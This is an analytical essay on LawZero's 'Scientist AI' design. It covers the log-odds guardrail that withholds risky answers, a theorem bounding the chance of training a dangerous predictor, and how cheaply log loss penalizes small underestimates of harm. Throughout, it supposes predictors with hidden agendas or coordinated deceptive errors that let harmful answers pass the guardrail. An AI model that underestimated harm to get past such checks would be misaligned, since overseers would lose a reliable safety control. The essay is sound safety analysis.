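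Developers would first sort the data. Measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs would count as facts, and everything else would become a record that someone made a claim. A web page about the flat Earth would be evidence about its author, and the predictor would have to judge separately whether the Earth is flat. The aim is to keep the predictor from imitating the people who wrote the text and their goals.

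Training would also exclude any reward for what happens after someone uses a prediction. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that starts with random weights, and so without coherent goals, and moves toward a target that has no goals either. The difficulty is preventing it from acquiring goals during training.

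### Hidden agendas in the posterior

The posterior itself might include theories with hidden agendas. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that such a theory would face a "double penalty". An agenda makes the theory longer, and 10 extra bits reduce its prior weight by a factor of 1,024. The agenda also tends to make the theory's predictions worse, which lowers its likelihood.

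The prior penalty is modest because ten bits are 6.9 nats and count once for the whole data set, not once per example. The likelihood penalty applies only if the agenda affects predictions about the data, so a theory that differs from the ordinary one only in some future situation loses no likelihood.

Averaging over theories gives stronger protection. Suppose a theory with a hidden agenda has 0.1% of the total weight and gives a real danger zero probability. It lowers the average estimate of that danger by only 0.1% of its value, so it can't make a serious risk look negligible.

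But this protects only the exact posterior. The trained network could underestimate a danger even if no theory with significant weight underestimates it. Bengio and colleagues suggest putting confidence intervals around the network's estimates and using stricter limits on harm when the intervals are wide.

### The guardrail

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from July 2026, deals with a network that has not yet reached the posterior. It requires a training objective J that is zero for the posterior P and positive for any other predictor Q:

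J(P) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 whenever Q differs from P

The design also includes a guardrail, which uses the predictor to check its own answers. The designers specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding software asks the predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is if the system stays silent, and calculates

increase in log-odds = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | no release)

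where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the increase is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose, the system withholds the answer.

Suppose releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 withholds the answer. LawZero describes a more obvious case, in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor assigns a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

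Many answers that each stay within the per-answer limit can still add up to a large increase in risk, so the whole deployment also has a limit, A_safe. For example, if 100 released answers each raised the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1, and the increases added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 18%. A predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass its guardrail would together raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, compared with releasing nothing.

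The posterior determines how large that increase is. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior may not reflect it, and the safety argument doesn't cover that case. The argument also depends on the unproven assumption that a guardrail based on the exact posterior would stay within A_safe.

### Loss bands and the safety bound

The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their loss J, and uses two quantities:

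- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, when the predictors come from random initialization.
- **C_bad** is the largest factor by which training raises the dangerous share within a band.

At any step of training, a predictor has some chance of being in each band. Within a band, the chance that it is dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

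chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

If at most one predictor in a million were dangerous in every band (R_shell), and training raised that share by a factor of at most 100 (C_bad), the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most 1 in 10,000. The hard part is showing that both numbers are small. If training always picked out the dangerous predictors in a band, C_bad would be large enough to cancel the small R_shell, and the bound would be useless.

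The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In his 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs about 100 good moves to win, the chance of winning by playing at random is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 2026 paper gives a similar example of a mental health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 of the chatbot's messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 1% is only illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

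### Cost and rarity are different claims

The abstract of *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also presents coordinated deception as costly, and a later passage calls the errors it would need "high-loss". The proof doesn't rely on this claim. It compares predictors with the same loss, so it works even if the dangerous ones have almost no excess loss, provided they are rare in their loss band.

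If every dangerous predictor had an excess loss above some known level, developers could rule them all out by training until the excess loss fell below that level. This protection wouldn't depend on dangerous predictors being rare. But to measure excess loss, developers would need to know the lowest achievable loss, which ordinary training on log loss doesn't reveal.

### What dangerous errors would cost under log loss

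How heavily a dangerous error is penalized depends on the objective, and requiring a unique minimum doesn't determine which objective to use. The figures below assume log loss, an obvious candidate, and treat the posterior's probabilities as the true ones. They are calculations based on those assumptions, not results from the paper.

If the predictor's estimate is ten times too low for the release that raises the chance of harm from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, the increase of 2.3 in the log-odds disappears and the guardrail lets the answer through. The excess loss is 0.00014 nats, as it is for any tenfold underestimate of that probability. Predicting 50.8% when the posterior probability is 50% has about the same excess loss.

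If the predictor makes this error on 10,000 queries, the total penalty is 1.4 nats. But if each of those releases has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the harm, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them does.

| Posterior probability of harm | Predictor's estimate | Shift in log-odds | Excess loss per query (nats) | Excess loss over 10,000 queries (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
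| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.014 | 141 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.3 | 0.00014 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 2.3 | 0.0000014 | 0.014 |

All three errors shift the guardrail's measure by the same amount, but their cost falls in proportion to the probability of harm.

Training might not detect a difference of 1.4 nats. Suppose it used one outcome, drawn at random from the posterior, for each of the 10,000 queries. On average, one outcome would be harmful, but there is a 37% chance that none would be. In that case, the biased predictor's total loss would be 0.9 nats lower than an accurate one's.

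Hiding an obvious danger adds far more loss. In the toxin example, suppose the chance of harm without a release is 1 in 100,000 and α is 1. To get the answer released, the predictor would have to lower its estimate from 30% to below 3 in 100,000, which would add about 2.5 nats of excess loss on that one query. Log loss would therefore strongly discourage hiding a few large risks, but not hiding many small ones.

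Other objectives that are minimized only at the posterior would penalize the same errors very differently. The next table compares the penalty for underestimating a 1 in 10,000 harm tenfold with the penalty for forecasting 55% when the posterior probability is 50%.

| Objective | Penalty for the harm error | Penalty for 55% instead of 50% | Harm error relative to the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
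| Brier score | 0.0000000081 | 0.0025 | 1/310,000 |
| Log loss | 0.00014 | 0.0050 | 1/36 |
| Squared error in log-odds | 5.3 | 0.040 | 130 times |

Squared error in the log-odds would penalize the errors that matter to the guardrail much more heavily than log loss does. But developers would need to know the posterior probability to calculate it, whereas log loss needs only outcomes. Tail-weighted scores also need only outcomes, but they can't make up for a shortage of harmful outcomes in the data.

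A Scientist AI's final training objective may not be log loss. Bengio and colleagues proposed methods such as GFlowNets, which train a network to match a distribution whose probabilities are known only up to a constant factor. Like log loss, these methods reach their optimum when the network gives the desired probabilities, but that doesn't determine how heavily they would penalize a particular error in a harm estimate.

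### Whether cheap errors would also be common

How much an error raises the loss affects how rare that error is among predictors whose loss falls within a given range. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* acknowledges in an appendix that dangerous predictors may be much less rare if harmful errors lie in "flat" directions, where the objective barely changes.

The simplest version of the rarity argument treats a predictor's errors as a random direction in a space with one dimension for each query. If 1% of the queries concern harm, they typically account for about 1% of the total squared error. If danger requires a share of at least 5%, the chance of reaching it with a million queries is below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰.

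Under log loss, however, the directions would not be equally likely. A small shift in the log-odds adds 2,500 times less loss at a probability of 1 in 10,000 than at 50%. Suppose all the harm probabilities are 1 in 10,000, all the others are 50%, and errors add the same average loss per query for both kinds. The 1% of queries about harm would then account for about 96% of the squared error in the log-odds, so large errors on those queries would be normal.

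To be dangerous, those errors would also have to lower the estimate of harm. If 10,000 errors were independent and each was equally likely to raise or lower the estimate, the chance that all of them lowered it would still be only about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. So the conclusion of the chatbot example depends on the errors being independent, and hardly at all on the figure of 1%.

A network's errors are not independent, because the same weights produce all its answers. For example, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's small network repeatedly missed the digit 3, mostly because of one faulty tendency. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band had a single fault that produced all 10,000 chatbot errors, R_shell would be at least 1 in 1,000. The appendix allows for this by counting only the effective number of independent errors that harm requires, which might be as high as 10,000 or as low as 1.

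The guardrail still works if the predictor underestimates H by the same factor with and without a release, because the difference in log-odds stays almost the same. But a predictor that has not learned how its answers affect the world would give H the same probability in both cases, so the guardrail would measure no increase and release everything.

This fault could also add little to the log loss. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000 with a release and 1 in 100,000 without one, the best single estimate for both is 5.5 in 100,000. Using it adds an average of 0.00002 nats per query. The fault requires no hidden goal or plan, but the resulting predictor could still meet the definition of dangerous.

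An untrained network that assigns every statement a probability of about 50% has the same fault. The appendix suggests that starting near 50% makes dangerous underestimates less likely, but that reasoning applies to a limit on the probability of harm, not on the difference. Releasing an untrained network's answers would do little damage, because they contain almost no information. The risk would come later, if the network learned to answer questions about toxins before it learned what people might do with the answers.

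### What the safeguards change

The design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* includes several safeguards, some of which would increase the penalty for such errors and others of which would make them less likely.

**Weight on safety queries** increases the penalty for dangerous bias. The objective is an average over queries, and the design reserves a minimum share of it for the guardrail's questions. If that share is 1% and the predictor makes the tenfold error on every one of those questions, the average log loss rises by 0.0000014 nats. At 50% it would rise by 0.00007 nats, and even at 100% by only 0.00014. Extra weight also trains the network more on these questions, which may make errors less common, but log loss still penalizes each error only slightly.

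**Training without rewards for consequences** is meant to make a dangerous bias less likely, but it doesn't change how heavily log loss penalizes one. If no reward depends on what happens after a release, even a bias that barely raises the loss brings the predictor no advantage. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results and choosing among saved versions of the predictor by how well they perform once deployed. A bias could still gain an advantage by accident, for example through a fault that happens to make training easier. The paper also concedes that it would be hard to confirm from the predictor's behavior that its training had no such rewards.

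In a comment on the 2025 proposal, Raymond D objected that its distinction between agents and non-agents is too sharp. A network that rates chess moves becomes a player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves. A guardrail's estimates likewise decide what the system releases. The bound avoids part of this objection because its definition of danger depends on the effects of the predictor's answers, whatever produced them. But the argument that C_bad is small still depends on training that doesn't favor harmful effects.

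**Conservative margins** increase the error needed for a harmful answer to be released, which raises the log loss penalty and probably makes such an error less likely. In the example where the true increase is 2.3, a threshold of α = 1 means the predictor must understate the increase by more than 1.3, for an excess loss of about 0.00006 nats. Lowering α to 0.1 raises this to about 0.00013 nats, but the system would also withhold more harmless answers. A margin protects well against errors of known size, but not if the predictor predicts no increase at all.

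**Searching the loss bands** could show that the estimated likelihood of dangerous bias is wrong, though it would not change the actual likelihood or how heavily log loss penalizes the bias. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones with similar losses. If they found many, they could reject the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Other safeguards could limit the harm if a dangerous predictor emerged. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes using Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system, with partly independent controls that check its assessments. An error in the predictor would then do harm only if the other controls missed it too.

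### What would settle the question

LawZero could help most by stating the training objective. Anyone could then calculate the penalty for a harm estimate that is ten times too low and compare it with the penalties for ordinary errors. The objective might be closer to the one in the last row of the table of objectives than to log loss.

Researchers could then test a predictor on harm queries with known answers. A simulator of rare accidents would work here too, if its designers set the probability of an accident with and without the release of certain information and asked the predictor for both probabilities. Whether the predictor's errors were in the same direction would matter more than their average size. Independent errors in random directions would largely cancel when averaged with their signs, so a large signed average would point to a shared fault.

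A small version of this test may be possible soon. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* called the full plan "not doable", but supported the short-term idea of training an existing language model to anticipate what could go wrong with a user's request. The 2026 design would start from random weights, though the paper suggests that experiments with a pretrained model could still provide evidence. Such experiments could measure errors on harm queries, but would reveal little about R_shell for predictors that start from random weights.

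R_shell would be the hardest quantity to estimate. Almost no randomly initialized network has a low loss, so researchers couldn't generate networks at random until they had enough in a low-loss band. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics. Even if those methods worked, finding no dangerous predictors in a random sample of 1,000 from one band would show, with 95% confidence, only that the dangerous share of that band was below about 0.3%. Support for a number as small as 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would have to come from a theory of how a network's errors depend on each other.

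C_bad may be easier to test. Researchers could compare predictors with similar losses and check whether anything that guides training, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which ones are dangerous. If it does, training could be favoring the dangerous ones even though nothing in the objective rewards harm.
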